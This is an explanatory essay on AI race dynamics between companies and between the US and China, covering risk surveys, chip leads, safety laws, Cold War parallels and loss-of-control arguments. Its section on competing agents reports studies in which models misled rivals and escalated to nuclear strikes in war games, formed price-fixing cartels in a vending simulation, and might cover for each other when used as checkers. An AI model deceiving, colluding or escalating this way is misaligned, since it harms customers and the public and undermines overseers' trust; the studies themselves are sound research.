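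On average, the experts gave competitive dynamics a 16.6% chance of causing catastrophic harm by late 2030 if companies and governments carried on as usual. This includes harm that causes more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses, which is a much lower threshold. The researchers stress that the figures summarize beliefs, not measured frequencies. The risk categories also overlap, so a cyberattack made possible by a rushed release could count under several of them.

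The experts thought that users and the general public were most exposed to AI risks, while developers and governments were most responsible for reducing them. An externality would produce this pattern with or without a race. Bengio and colleagues report that most efforts to manage the risks remain voluntary, which leaves companies free to revise them when a rival gets ahead.

The surveyed experts also estimated the risks if developers and governments took practical steps to reduce them. Five risks, including dangerous capabilities and AI-enabled weapons, still had more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. Competitive dynamics fell to between 5% and 10%, so the experts apparently consider it one of the more manageable severe risks.

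## Are the United States and China in a race, and does it weaken safety?

American politicians and executives often cite China when they argue against slowing AI down or regulating it. The two countries certainly compete over AI, but there is much less evidence that the Chinese government is trying to build superintelligence first. The safety laws that American states have passed so far would probably reduce the United States' lead very little.

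### The case that they are racing

The Trump administration called its AI Action Plan of July 2025 *Winning the Race*. The plan opens with the claim that the United States is "in a race to achieve global dominance" (quoted in Arbel and Tokson, *The AI Race Isn't Real*, 2026). According to the plan, the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and gain broad economic and military benefits.

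On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic said the industry should slow down so that safety measures could catch up, and Elon Musk and Sam Altman publicly agreed. The next day, a reporter asked Trump whether AI companies should slow down or face regulation. *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (Superville and Tang, 2026) reports that he replied that the United States was leading China and added, "I want to keep it that way because whoever wins AI wins". He accepted that AI needed some regulation but gave no details.

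Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that racing could also make AI safer, because the United States could use part of a healthy lead to work on alignment at the most dangerous moment. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, reply that this depends on the government choosing to use its lead that way, and on China not going to war to prevent an American victory. They think the current administration has shown little concern for alignment. Trump's answer in September supports them, since he treated the lead as something to protect. A lead of a few months may also be too short to use for alignment work.

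Anthropic's May policy paper, *2028* (2026), makes a similar case for a longer lead. It argues that if Chinese companies are close behind, American ones will feel more pressure to release models without prudent testing, and governments will hesitate to regulate. Anthropic thinks the United States could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by tightening its controls on chip exports and stopping distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of another developer's model. The company also fears what the Chinese Communist Party would do with the best AI, since the party already uses AI for censorship and surveillance.

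Anthropic would gain commercially if its Chinese rivals fell behind, but its safety argument is consistent with Armstrong and colleagues' model, in which a larger gap between two teams makes the winner more careful. In Stafford and colleagues' model, however, a capable follower with no other way to catch up may gamble on an unsafe system, a danger that Anthropic's argument omits.

### How large is the American lead?

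The answer depends on what one measures. The estimates below come from four sources: Anthropic; Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*; *The Myth of the AI Race*, a 2026 *Foreign Affairs* article by former Pentagon official Colin Kahl; and *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, a 2025 post by blogger Scott Alexander. Alexander's figures are projections by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank.

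| What they compare | Estimate | Source |
|---|---|---|
| **Best models** | US at least several months ahead | Anthropic, May 2026 |
| **Best models** | US two to three months ahead, down from 12 to 14 | Asia Society, 2026 |
| **Share of the world's AI computing power** | US companies about 70%, Chinese companies about 10% | Kahl, January 2026 |
| **Computing power of chips produced** | Huawei 4% of Nvidia's total in 2026 and 2% in 2027 | Anthropic, May 2026 |
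| **Computing power added in 2026** | US 31 times as much as China without chip smuggling, 10 times with it | Alexander, 2025 |

The gap between American and Chinese models is much smaller than the gap in chips. Alexander estimates that ten times as much computing power gives a lead of one to two years, so Chinese companies are doing better than expected from their chips alone. Anthropic says this is because they have talented researchers, get around the export controls and copy American models through distillation. It has accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with its models.

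Asia Society points out that the gap between American and Chinese models narrowed while the United States was tightening its chip export controls, which suggests that withholding chips can't preserve a lead. Anthropic thinks China would have caught up or pulled ahead without the controls. Executives at Chinese AI companies lend this view some support by naming the chip shortage as one of their main constraints.

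Spending is harder to compare. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that the Chinese developer Zhipu has raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone has invested $13 billion in OpenAI. American companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centers. But much of China's money comes from the state. Anthropic puts the Chinese government's investment in AI and chips at tens of billions of dollars, and *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) cites a Bank of China announcement of 1 trillion yuan, or about $140 billion.

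Alexandr Wang, then head of the American company Scale AI, told a congressional subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. His claim is hard to reconcile with the figures for private spending. His company was also selling AI services to the Pentagon.

### Several contests and no finish line

Kahl argues that the United States and China are competing in several areas, and that a lead in one doesn't bring a lead in the others. Kahl and Mitre count at least five separate races in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*. American companies have the best models and by far the most computing power. China may do better at building AI into robots, factories and vehicles, and at selling cheaper systems around the world. Kahl thinks the best Chinese models are nearly as good as the American ones for everyday tasks such as translating documents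 or writing routine code.

Arbel and Tokson object to the word "race" because AI has no finish line and knowledge spreads quickly. OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024 and said little about how it worked. Competitors could still see from the release that the approach was worth pursuing, and DeepSeek had its own reasoning model four months later. A leader that speeds up may therefore speed up its rivals too. Arbel and Tokson concede that some technological leads have lasted for decades, as in stealth aircraft and the machines that print the most advanced chips, but those leads depend on factories and on skills that are hard to write down.

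Countries can be in a race without a finish line if their reward depends on being ahead. Anthropic also dislikes the word "race" because it implies a finish line, yet it wants the United States to have as long a lead as possible. The lack of a finish line is a better objection to the idea that the winner will dominate permanently than to the word "race". That idea is the main reason people give for accepting a large risk of disaster to win.

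Recursive self-improvement could give the leader a lasting advantage. Anthropic expects a lead in computing power to compound, because a company with more chips can run more experiments, find better algorithms and use its models to build their successors. Arbel and Tokson expect diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and electricity to slow the leader, so that rivals catch up once their own systems start to improve themselves. If they are right, being first would bring a lead of only a few months, which would hardly justify a serious safety risk.

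### What the Chinese government wants from AI

In 2017 China's government announced that it wanted the country to be a world leader in AI by 2030. Its plans since then have mostly been about applying AI. According to Transformer, the AI+ Initiative, China's most comprehensive national AI strategy, never mentions AGI or superintelligence. Its priorities are to spread AI through industry, boost the economy and cope with demographic problems. The five-year plan of March 2026 says only that China will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". The government has also made no concerted effort to pool the country's computing power, which a state project to build AGI would probably require.

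Some Chinese companies are more ambitious. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have said they want to build AGI. *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*, a reply to Alexander, warns against relying on the government's apparent lack of interest, because the Communist Party has often redirected huge amounts of money once it saw a strategic opportunity. China's shortage of chips also makes its intentions harder to judge, since a country that can't match its rival's data centers has good reason to concentrate on applications, whatever it would do with more chips. Rendall and colleagues conclude only that China isn't obviously racing to superintelligence "at any rate in public".

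The United States hasn't consistently behaved like a country in a race either. In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200, the company's second most powerful AI chip, to approved Chinese customers. The race to AGI is much easier to see among companies, most of them American. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, describes two separate races, one between a handful of companies and one between the superpowers, and calls both "barely controlled".

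### China as an argument against regulation

On his first day back in office, in January 2025, Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI, which had required AI companies to report basic safety information to the government. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the view that a country should give up rules that might slow its developers, because outrunning its adversary matters most. Senator Ted Cruz argued similarly in May 2025 that the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation" instead of adopting European-style regulation.

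Companies and lobbyists have used the same argument against state laws. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers to test their most powerful models for safety before release. A website funded by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, but his main stated objection was that it singled out models by their size instead of by how risky their uses were. In 2025 supporters of a ten-year ban on state AI regulation also cited competition with China, but the Senate dropped the ban.

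Other safety rules have passed despite the argument. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, require the largest developers to publish safety policies and report serious incidents. Trump also signed the voluntary White House accord on safety audits about two weeks after he refused to call for a slowdown.

It is hard to tell how many of the defeated rules would have survived without competition from China, because companies that dislike regulation would have opposed many of them anyway. DeepSeek released its R1 model on the same day Trump revoked Biden's order, so R1 can't have been the reason for the revocation, though David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, said it showed that Trump had been right. The argument that regulation would help China is also older than today's AI. In 2018, Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that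 restricting innovation in areas such as facial recognition would leave American companies behind Chinese ones.

Believing in the race doesn't always lead to weaker rules. Axios reported that officials in Biden's administration calculated every move on AI to keep China from winning. They restricted chip exports, but they also required safety reports. Trump's officials faced the same rival and dropped the reporting requirement.

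Alexander points out that some people who say safety rules would help China, including Sacks, have also supported selling it advanced American chips, which would shrink America's lead far more. Sacks argues that winning means the world runs on American technology, and that exports help achieve that. This makes his support for chip sales consistent, but it doesn't explain why foreign customers would stop buying from a company that had to publish a safety policy.

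Pentagon officials are the clearest example of people knowingly accepting more risk because of the rivalry. Secretary Pete Hegseth, who signed the January memorandum on "imperfect alignment", justified faster adoption by saying that "speed wins" in a military AI race.

### Safety in China

Chinese developers have published much less about safety than American ones. Anthropic reports that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese AI companies had published any safety test results as of 2025, and none had published results on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks. When US government testers used a common jailbreaking technique, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. Many Chinese developers also release their models' weights, which lets anyone remove any safeguards.

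These results fit the prediction that followers cut corners, but they don't establish it. A company with less money and fewer customers asking about safety might cut corners even without a race. Chinese regulators also had other priorities. Since August 2023 they have required public chatbot providers to assess the security of their services, with particular attention to political content.

That began to change in the second half of 2026. Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, cites an analysis of 857 model releases between 2021 and 15 September 2026, in which only 3.6%, or about 31, came with a safety report from the developer. Within weeks of that cutoff, several of China's leading companies had done more:

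- Tencent published an 81-page report on its Hy4 model, including tests of extreme risks by independent evaluators.
- DeepSeek paid an outside group to assess whether V4 Pro could escape human control.
- Moonshot reduced the hacking abilities of Kimi K3.1 Pro.
- Zhipu carried out security reviews before releasing the weights of GLM 5.3 in stages.
- Alibaba added safeguards to its latest flagship model and kept a more powerful version closed.

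Moonshot's decision is the most telling of these, because it made the product less capable. Alibaba may also have had commercial reasons, since Anthropic had noted in May that Chinese companies were starting to keep their best models to themselves.

The government moved in the same direction. In September it published version 3.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework, which now explicitly covers loss of control, and officials have since announced plans for a law covering the whole life cycle of AI. Thorbecke attributes the change partly to foreign debates about extreme risks and partly to growing pressure at home. She also thinks the Communist Party is so obsessed with control that it has little reason to tolerate machines nobody can control.

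Chinese developers have become more open about safety during intense competition with American companies, which is hard to reconcile with the view that rivalry always lowers standards. But this improvement has lasted only a few weeks, and a planned law may turn out to be weak.

American policy may have made this progress harder. Samm Sacks, a researcher at the think tank New America, was at a conference in Shanghai when the White House published its action plan. One Chinese participant said the plan's opening line about global dominance made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety measures. The News International's *Is AI race with China makes safety second priority?* (2026) cites Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, who says China has become reluctant to discuss either safety or export controls because Americans habitually link the two.

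### Does talk of a race create one?

In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) warned that merely describing AI development as a race could encourage developers to cut corners on safety and increase the risk of conflict. Ó hÉigeartaigh has since concluded, in a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".

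Arbel and Tokson explain how such a story could come true. If American leaders believe China is racing, they invest more and regulate less. Chinese leaders then see the investment as a threat and respond in kind, which seems to confirm what the Americans believed. This is a security dilemma that starts with a mistake, as the missile gap did. According to a *New Yorker* report that Transformer cites, Sam Altman warned US intelligence officials in 2017 of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and asked for billions of dollars in public money so that OpenAI could compete with it. One official later concluded that this was just a sales pitch.

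The best reply is that the rivalry is real enough to alarm both sides even without speeches about a race. China had announced its goal for 2030 before American fears of losing an AI race took hold, and Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh themselves wrote that the rhetoric also reflected "real shifts in strategy". New capabilities can also alarm people. After Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that is unusually good at finding software flaws, a Chinese security analyst wrote that China was "still sharpening our swords" while the other side had a fully automatic Gatling gun. Export controls meant to hold China back would look hostile even if American officials never used the word "race".

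China's five-year plan, released eight months after the American action plan of July 2025, was still cautious about AGI, which suggests that American talk of a race was not driving Chinese policy. China could yet respond, or could be responding in secret, but so far race talk has had a more visible effect on American arguments about regulation than on Chinese policy.

### What safety rules would cost the American lead

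Alexander estimates the cost of safety rules. He thinks METR and Apollo Research, two nonprofits that test AI models, spend about $5 million and $15 million a year, so he assumes a company would spend $25 million to do similar tests itself. He expects a model such as GPT-6 to cost at least $25 billion to train, so the tests would add 0.1% to the cost. If training cost a tenth as much, they would add 1%.

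People at AI companies told Alexander that the main burdens of the rules would be complexity, staffing and delay, and suggested counting them all as 1% of training costs. He adds another 1% for rules that safety advocates might ask for next, such as outside audits and checks on chip locations. An American advantage of 10 to 1 in computing power would then fall to about 9.8 to 1. If an advantage of that size is worth one to two years, as he estimates, the rules would shorten the American lead by three to six days. By the same arithmetic, selling China enough chips to cut the advantage to 2 to 1 would shorten it by 8 to 17 months.

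Safety rules might even protect the US lead. SB 53 makes companies report how they secure the weights of unreleased models, and better security would make it harder for China to steal them. Tracking where chips go would also help the government stop smuggling.

*Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China* argues that the main burden of compliance is the friction it creates, which doesn't show up in a budget. Its example is Facebook, where legal staff are about 2,000 of 80,000 employees but slow the company down by much more than 2.5%. Rules also tend to accumulate, and they may put off some of the young researchers that AI companies want to hire. Alexander's 1% estimate already allows for delay, but it comes from informal conversations, and neither writer has measured how much time the rules take up.

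Small delays matter more if the lead is short. A month's delay would use up 4% to 8% of the one- to two-year lead that Alexander infers from computing power, but a third to a half of the two- to three-month lead that Asia Society reports for the best models. Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act requires government approval before a company releases a model, so either law seems unlikely to cause a month's delay.

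Every month of a deliberate slowdown reduces the US lead unless China slows down too. Competition with China is therefore a much stronger argument against a slowdown than against a duty to publish a safety policy. Trump cited China in September 2026 when asked about a slowdown. Amodei partly accepts the argument against a slowdown, since he would slow down only if China wouldn't catch up as a result.

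## Do AI systems become less safe when they compete with one another?

Governments and companies are handing more decisions to AI systems, so a contest between owners can become a contest between their systems. Competition could make a system less safe during training, if its developer rewards whatever wins, or after release, when a system that behaves well alone meets others with opposing goals. There is some evidence for both, nearly all from simulations. In some of these, the systems stopped competing and fixed prices.

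### Training a model to win an audience

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write messages that people would prefer. The models wrote sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for political candidates and social media posts about news events. A third model, GPT-4o-mini, simulated an audience of 20 people with different personalities, who chose between two messages. El and Zou then trained each model on the winning messages. In one version of the training, the model also learned to predict what the audience thought of each message.

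The table gives the results for that version. A larger model, GPT-4o, checked the messages for false or misleading claims.

| Task | Model | Contests won against its untrained version | Misleading messages before training | Misleading messages after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Sales** | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| **Sales** | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| **Elections** | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
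| **Elections** | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| **Social media** | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |
| **Social media** | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |

Misleading messages became more common in five of the six rows, although El and Zou had told the models to be truthful. The change was largest in Qwen's social media posts, one of which raised the death toll of a bombing from "at least 78" to 80. But most of the increases were small. About three more of Llama's sales pitches per thousand were misleading, and the checker's results for the untrained model varied by more than that between runs. The paper's abstract reports this increase as a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, alongside a 6.3% gain in sales that came from the other version of the training.

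The results also depended on the simulated audience. When El and Zou described its members by age, income and education instead of personality, training again increased misleading sales pitches and populist rhetoric, but on average it left election disinformation unchanged and slightly reduced encouragement of unsafe behavior.

Real people also preferred the sales pitches Llama wrote after training, choosing them in 520 of 925 comparisons. But they only said which product they would rather buy. El and Zou accept that real users might punish invented claims, for example by returning a "silicone" watch case that turns out to be something else and leaving a bad review.

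The experiment didn't include a rival company, and both messages in each training comparison came from the same model. A monopolist that wanted to sell more could train its model the same way. The results therefore show a danger in rewarding persuasion, and competition adds to that danger if it makes companies more eager to reward persuasion.

### Selection without a plan

The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that ruthless AI systems might spread even if nobody trained them to be ruthless. Natural selection requires only that individuals differ, that later ones resemble earlier ones, and that some spread more than others. AI systems meet these conditions because developers copy and modify what works and users abandon what doesn't.

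Hendrycks expects selection to favor "selfish" traits, which expand AI's influence at people's expense, whether or not the AI intends this. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) gives the example of AIs that help people develop more intelligent systems that happen to be harder to interpret. People then have more capable systems but less control over them.

Even a small advantage in how fast they spread can let careless AI agents outnumber careful ones. Suppose that 1% of agents skip a safety check and therefore spread 10% faster than careful agents in each generation. The ratio of careless to careful agents then grows by a factor of 1.1 per generation, and careless agents become the majority after 49 generations. With a 50% advantage, this takes 12 generations.

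The weak point is that, unlike in natural selection, developers choose what they select for. They can discard an agent for skipping the check, and customers and regulators can press them to do so. In the example where careless agents have a 10% advantage, their share stops growing if people remove one in eleven of them per generation, because 1.1 × 10/11 = 1.

A defender of the argument can plausibly reply that developers aren't free to choose, since one who discards profitable agents may lose to one who keeps them. But the danger then depends on rivalry among developers. Developers also can't select against a fault they don't notice. When they do notice one, selection sometimes improves safety. For example, Anthropic's and Google's newer models cheated less than some older ones in Gray Swan's tests.

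### Language models in simulated crises

AI agents might also behave worse once they face an opponent, whatever their training. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) put eight copies of the same model each in charge of a fictional country for 14 simulated days. They tested five models, with ten runs in each of three scenarios. Every model built up its military in every scenario, including one that began without a conflict.

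GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never took nuclear action. About 0.2% of GPT-3.5's actions were nuclear, as were about 7% of those taken by a version of GPT-4 without safety training. That version once justified a nuclear attack partly with the words "We have it! Let's use it." Rivera and colleagues called their work a proof of concept. The steady buildup also doesn't show that the agents were reacting to one another, for the same reason that rising military budgets in two countries don't show that the countries are reacting to each other. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) cites a 2025 study that found similar results in 12 newer models.

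In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran a more detailed simulation in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led rival nuclear powers. They played 21 games, or 329 turns in total. In each turn, both sides announced an intention and then chose one of 30 actions, from surrender to all-out nuclear war, without seeing the other's choice.

In 95% of the games, at least one side reached the level of a limited nuclear strike or higher on the escalation scale. This count includes some threats, because the scale ranks a threat to destroy cities above a limited strike. GPT-5.2 reached that level in one of its six games without a deadline and in all eight with one. No model ever chose even a symbolic concession. The models also misled each other. At the higher levels of escalation, 60 to 70% of Claude's actions went further than it had announced.

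The rules encouraged much of this behavior. The side that chose the more extreme action usually gained territory, and a side that gained enough territory won. In one scenario, failing to strike first meant "certain destruction", according to the instructions. Recklessness could be the sensible choice, as it could be for the trailing players in Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment with people.

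The simulation also included random accidents that replaced a model's choice with a more extreme one. Two of the three all-out nuclear attacks resulted from these accidents. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, counts 46 accidents and criticizes Payne for including their results in the totals for the models' behavior.

### How much does the opponent matter?

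An ideal test would put the same model in the same crisis with and without an opponent. Two papers from August 2026 come fairly close to this. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to recommend actions in 151 written scenarios, with no opponent responding. In crises that could turn nuclear, the models chose a nuclear threat or strike in 8% to 23% of answers, and none chose a strike more than about 2% of the time.

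These rates are much lower than Payne's, but a game with many turns gives each side many chances to use nuclear weapons. The scenarios and most of the models were also different. And when Jensen and colleagues asked a model the same question about escalation five times, all five answers agreed in only 43% of cases.

In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) gave nine models a single decision against an opponent that had no nuclear weapons and couldn't retaliate. GPT-5.2 launched a nuclear attack in all 30 English-language runs of a scenario in which it was already winning. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 40% of runs. Its launch rate rose to 93% when Touchent told it to write out its reasoning in English, but was 37% when told to do so in Japanese.

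Fear of the opponent can't explain these attacks. The prompt is a more likely cause, since it described the country's leaders as expecting to win and contained nothing about civilians. GPT-5.2 was also one of the three models in Payne's games, so some of the aggression there may have come from the instruction to win, regardless of the opponent.

Chupilkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, varied the number of opponents directly. Agents repeatedly chose whether to attack or do nothing, and the game ended as soon as anyone attacked. The payoffs ranked outcomes as in a prisoner's dilemma. Chupilkin ran 320 games with four models, 80 under each set of conditions:

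| Conditions | Games that ended in war |
|---|---|
| **Two agents, unknown number of rounds** | 65% |
| **Three agents** | 81.3% |
| **Two agents who know there are ten rounds** | 100% |
| **Two agents who can send messages** | 42.5% |

War broke out more often in games with more agents, partly because each extra agent is another that could attack. If every agent had a 41% chance of attacking, war would break out in 65% of games with two agents and 79% with three, without any agent becoming more aggressive. The models differed widely in how readily they attacked, which makes this effect smaller, so the third agent may also have made the others more likely to attack. More encouragingly, agents used messages to promise restraint and build trust, although nothing bound them to keep their promises.

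None of these games closely resembles how governments use AI. Payne told Axios (*AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios*, 2026) that nobody was giving a chatbot "the keys to missile silos", but that militaries already use such systems to advise people. Their advice can still do harm by making escalation seem normal. But a human commander can ask for other options, and knows that a nuclear war would kill real people.

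Small changes in wording also affect the results of such games. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) reports that agents cooperated more when the instructions described the same payoffs in moral terms. The simulations are therefore better evidence of what models can do than of how often they would do it.

### When rivals fix prices instead

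Markets are a more realistic setting, because companies already use software to set prices. Andon Labs, an AI testing company, created Vending-Bench 2, in which an agent runs a simulated vending machine business for a year. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, the agent buys stock, sets prices and deals with suppliers, some of them hostile. In a version called Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run machines at the same location and can email, trade with and pay one another.

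In July 2026, Andon Labs put GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and the Chinese model Kimi K3 in the Arena. All three were buying drinks for $1.50 a bottle. According to a TechCrunch article quoted by Reece (2026), Sol proposed a minimum price of $2.15, then cut its own price to $2.14 when the others agreed. The Japanese site TechFeed reports that Sol finished with about $7,400, Claude with about $7,000 and Kimi with about $3,200.

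Sol's move made sense in the short run. If three sellers share the customers equally at $2.15, each earns 65 cents on a third of the bottles, or about 22 cents per bottle sold by the group. A seller that takes all the customers at $2.14 earns 64 cents on every bottle. One day of cheating therefore earns about as much as three days of honoring the agreement. If cheating ends the agreement the next day and competition then wipes out everyone's profits, cheating pays only when the agreement would otherwise have lasted less than three days. Software that notices a price cut within minutes reduces the gain from cheating, which could make such agreements more stable.

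Other models have also colluded. Futurism reported in February that Claude Opus 4.6 formed a cartel in the Arena, and Distill Intelligence's *Andon Labs* says Claude Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in most of its runs. Retail Systems' *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* says misbehavior is more pronounced in the Arena than when agents work alone. This comparison matters most, but some of the difference is inevitable because an agent without rivals has nobody to collude with. The test also scores agents only on their final bank balance, whereas a real company would have to worry about competition law.

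Collusion didn't seem to remove all competitive pressure, either. Claude Opus 5 averaged about $11,200 across five runs without rivals, compared with about $7,000 in the July Arena round. One round is weak evidence, but it suggests that rivals still reduced its profits, as they should in a healthy market.

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) found that pricing agents in simulated markets with few sellers quickly reached prices and profits above the competitive level without being told to collude. One of the reasons was that the agents avoided starting price wars. Seemingly harmless changes to their instructions substantially affected how high prices rose, so a company could end up with a colluding agent without intending to.

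Simpler programs can also learn to collude on prices by trial and error, as *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) notes. Economists had shown this by 2020, so the danger isn't specific to language models.

In these experiments, competing agents sometimes restrained themselves instead of racing to the bottom, but they did so for their own benefit and at their customers' expense. Cooperation among agents could also weaken human control. If a company uses one agent to check another's work, it relies on them not to cover for each other. In 2026, AI agents acted as a group in a real incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

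### Do the agents add a danger of their own?

The rivalry between competing AI agents comes mostly from the people who build and use them. People told the models to win, decided that only profit or territory counted, and chose which messages to reward in training. A developer that rewarded accuracy as well as sales would put different pressure on its model. If competition makes companies reluctant to do that, the companies are the cause of the harm, even though it comes from their software.

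But the choice of model also matters. In one of Payne's scenarios, a test of a country's loyalty to its allies, Claude and Gemini escalated to threats of strategic nuclear attack within 16 turns. Two copies of GPT-5.2 played the same scenario for 40 turns and never went beyond mentioning nuclear weapons. People had set up the same contest in both cases, but each was a single game, so chance may have played a part. Two governments that want to avoid war could therefore face different risks depending on which models they use for advice.

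Agents can also behave in ways their owners neither asked for nor expected. The day after the Arena round in which Claude Opus 5 joined the price-fixing agreement, Anthropic said that the model had the lowest rate of deceptive behavior among its recent models, according to TechFeed. Anthropic's claim could still be true, because a model that rarely deceives its user may still make a deal with a competitor. A company that tests its agent only in isolation could miss this behavior.

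Competition between AI systems therefore adds a danger that rivalry among their owners can have effects that no owner chose. This danger is probably modest while people review what agents recommend, and larger where agents set prices or respond to threats faster than anyone can check. So far, the evidence that competition itself makes agents less safe is much weaker than the evidence that instructions and rewards do.

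## Where does the Cold War comparison hold, and where does it fail?

Fear of falling behind and exaggerated reports of a rival's strength drove much of the Cold War arms race, and both are easy to find in AI. The two contests are much less alike in who is competing, what they are building and how quickly a lead can disappear.

| | Cold War arms race | AI since 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| **Who competes** | Two governments, which bought the weapons and decided how to use them | A handful of companies, most of them American, with governments behind them |
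| **What counts as winning** | Safety from attack, and influence abroad | Customers and revenue; for some people, building superintelligence first |
| **Civilian value** | Little | Large, because the same models serve businesses, the public and armies |
| **Can rivals see each other's progress?** | Poorly at first, then well enough to count launchers from space | They can see data centers and released models, but not much of what companies keep in-house |
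| **Who bears an accident** | Mostly the country that caused it, unless it started a war | Users and bystanders today; possibly everyone if a superintelligence escaped control |
| **How fast a lead can change** | Over years | Over months, and perhaps faster if AI takes over AI research |

No authority stood above the American and Soviet governments, whereas a single American law could bind most of the companies building the best AI models. The Cold War comparison therefore makes rivalry among companies look harder to restrain than it is. But restraint between countries is harder when companies build the technology. An American president could order fewer missiles, but a president who promised China to slow AI development would have to impose the slowdown on companies that the government doesn't own.

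Restraint also means giving up more in AI. A government that built fewer missiles saved money, while a company that holds back a better model loses income and the public loses the model's benefits. As long as companies use their largest data centers to build commercial products, it seems doubtful that a project to build superintelligence would be easy to tell apart from civilian AI. Katzke and Futerman think it would be, since it would need the very largest data centers.

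Satellites ended fears of a missile gap because a missile launcher has only one purpose, but a photograph of a data center doesn't show whether its chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles and that measurements of its abilities are imprecise, so two governments could look at the same evidence and each conclude that it was ahead. They also note that AI isn't yet as secret as nuclear weapons were. An AI version of the missile gap would probably be about models that nobody outside the company that built them has seen.

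The bombs that fell at Goldsboro endangered Americans, and Mayak's waste harmed people in the Soviet Union. An AI system that escaped control might harm its developer's rivals as much as the developer, so each side has a direct interest in the other's precautions. The United States had a similar interest in Soviet precautions during the Cold War, because an unauthorized Soviet launch could have destroyed American cities. Rendall and colleagues note that the United States shared information about permissive action links, the coded locks on nuclear weapons, with the Soviet Union. They suggest sharing alignment methods for the same reason. But unlike a lock, which doesn't make a bomb more powerful, a method that makes AI do what people want may also make it more useful to a rival.

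Perhaps the most important difference is how vulnerable the side that is behind is. The Soviet Union had far fewer missiles than the United States in the early 1960s, but a country can deter an attack as long as enough of its missiles would survive to retaliate. People who think the AI race is more dangerous believe that second place offers no such protection.

### Does the winner take all?

A January 2026 essay from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, argues that the first country to build AGI would gain a near-permanent advantage, so each country has to launch an unfinished and unsafe system before its rival does. The essay calls the present situation the "suicide region", in which Washington and Beijing both know that the technology could ruin them, but each is more afraid that the other will get it first. It concludes that the rational move is to ignore the danger, because everyone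 shares the danger but only the winner gains the advantage.

Katzke and Futerman assume the same prize but reach the opposite conclusion. In one of their examples, the United States thinks a superintelligence it built would have a 10% chance of escaping control. It also thinks that if it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will build one, which it considers just as bad as losing control. A government that cares only about its own survival would then build its own, since that is the smaller risk.

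The Lowy Institute essay assumes that a country that holds back is certain to be defeated, which in effect replaces the 20% with 100%. On that assumption, any risk short of certain disaster looks acceptable. But if an agreement lowered the chance of a Chinese project to 5%, a government with the same fears would do better to wait. The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether a rival can be stopped or persuaded to stop.

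Katzke and Futerman also argue that the risk of losing control of a superintelligence rises with the military advantage it would offer. To give its owner a decisive advantage, it would have to defeat rival AI systems as well as armies. That would probably require an extremely rapid jump in ability, leaving developers little time to work out how to control it. Anyone who becomes more confident that a superintelligence would provide this advantage should therefore become more worried about losing control of it. If the risk of escape in the example were 30% instead of 10%, the United States should hold back even with a 20% chance that China would go ahead.

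The belief that the winner takes all is a reason to race only if the winner keeps control of the AI system. Katzke and Futerman warn that even then, the few people who commanded the system would have a decisive advantage over everyone else in their own country, which would make a coup much easier.

The connection between the prize and the danger isn't certain, since a system could improve very quickly and still do what its developers intended. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely loss of control is. Rendall and colleagues expect policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction for now, which makes them less likely to start a war over it but also less likely to guard against it. Governments are familiar with military superiority but not with machines that escape their owners' control, so leaders could easily come to believe in the prize, and race for it, without believing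 in the danger.

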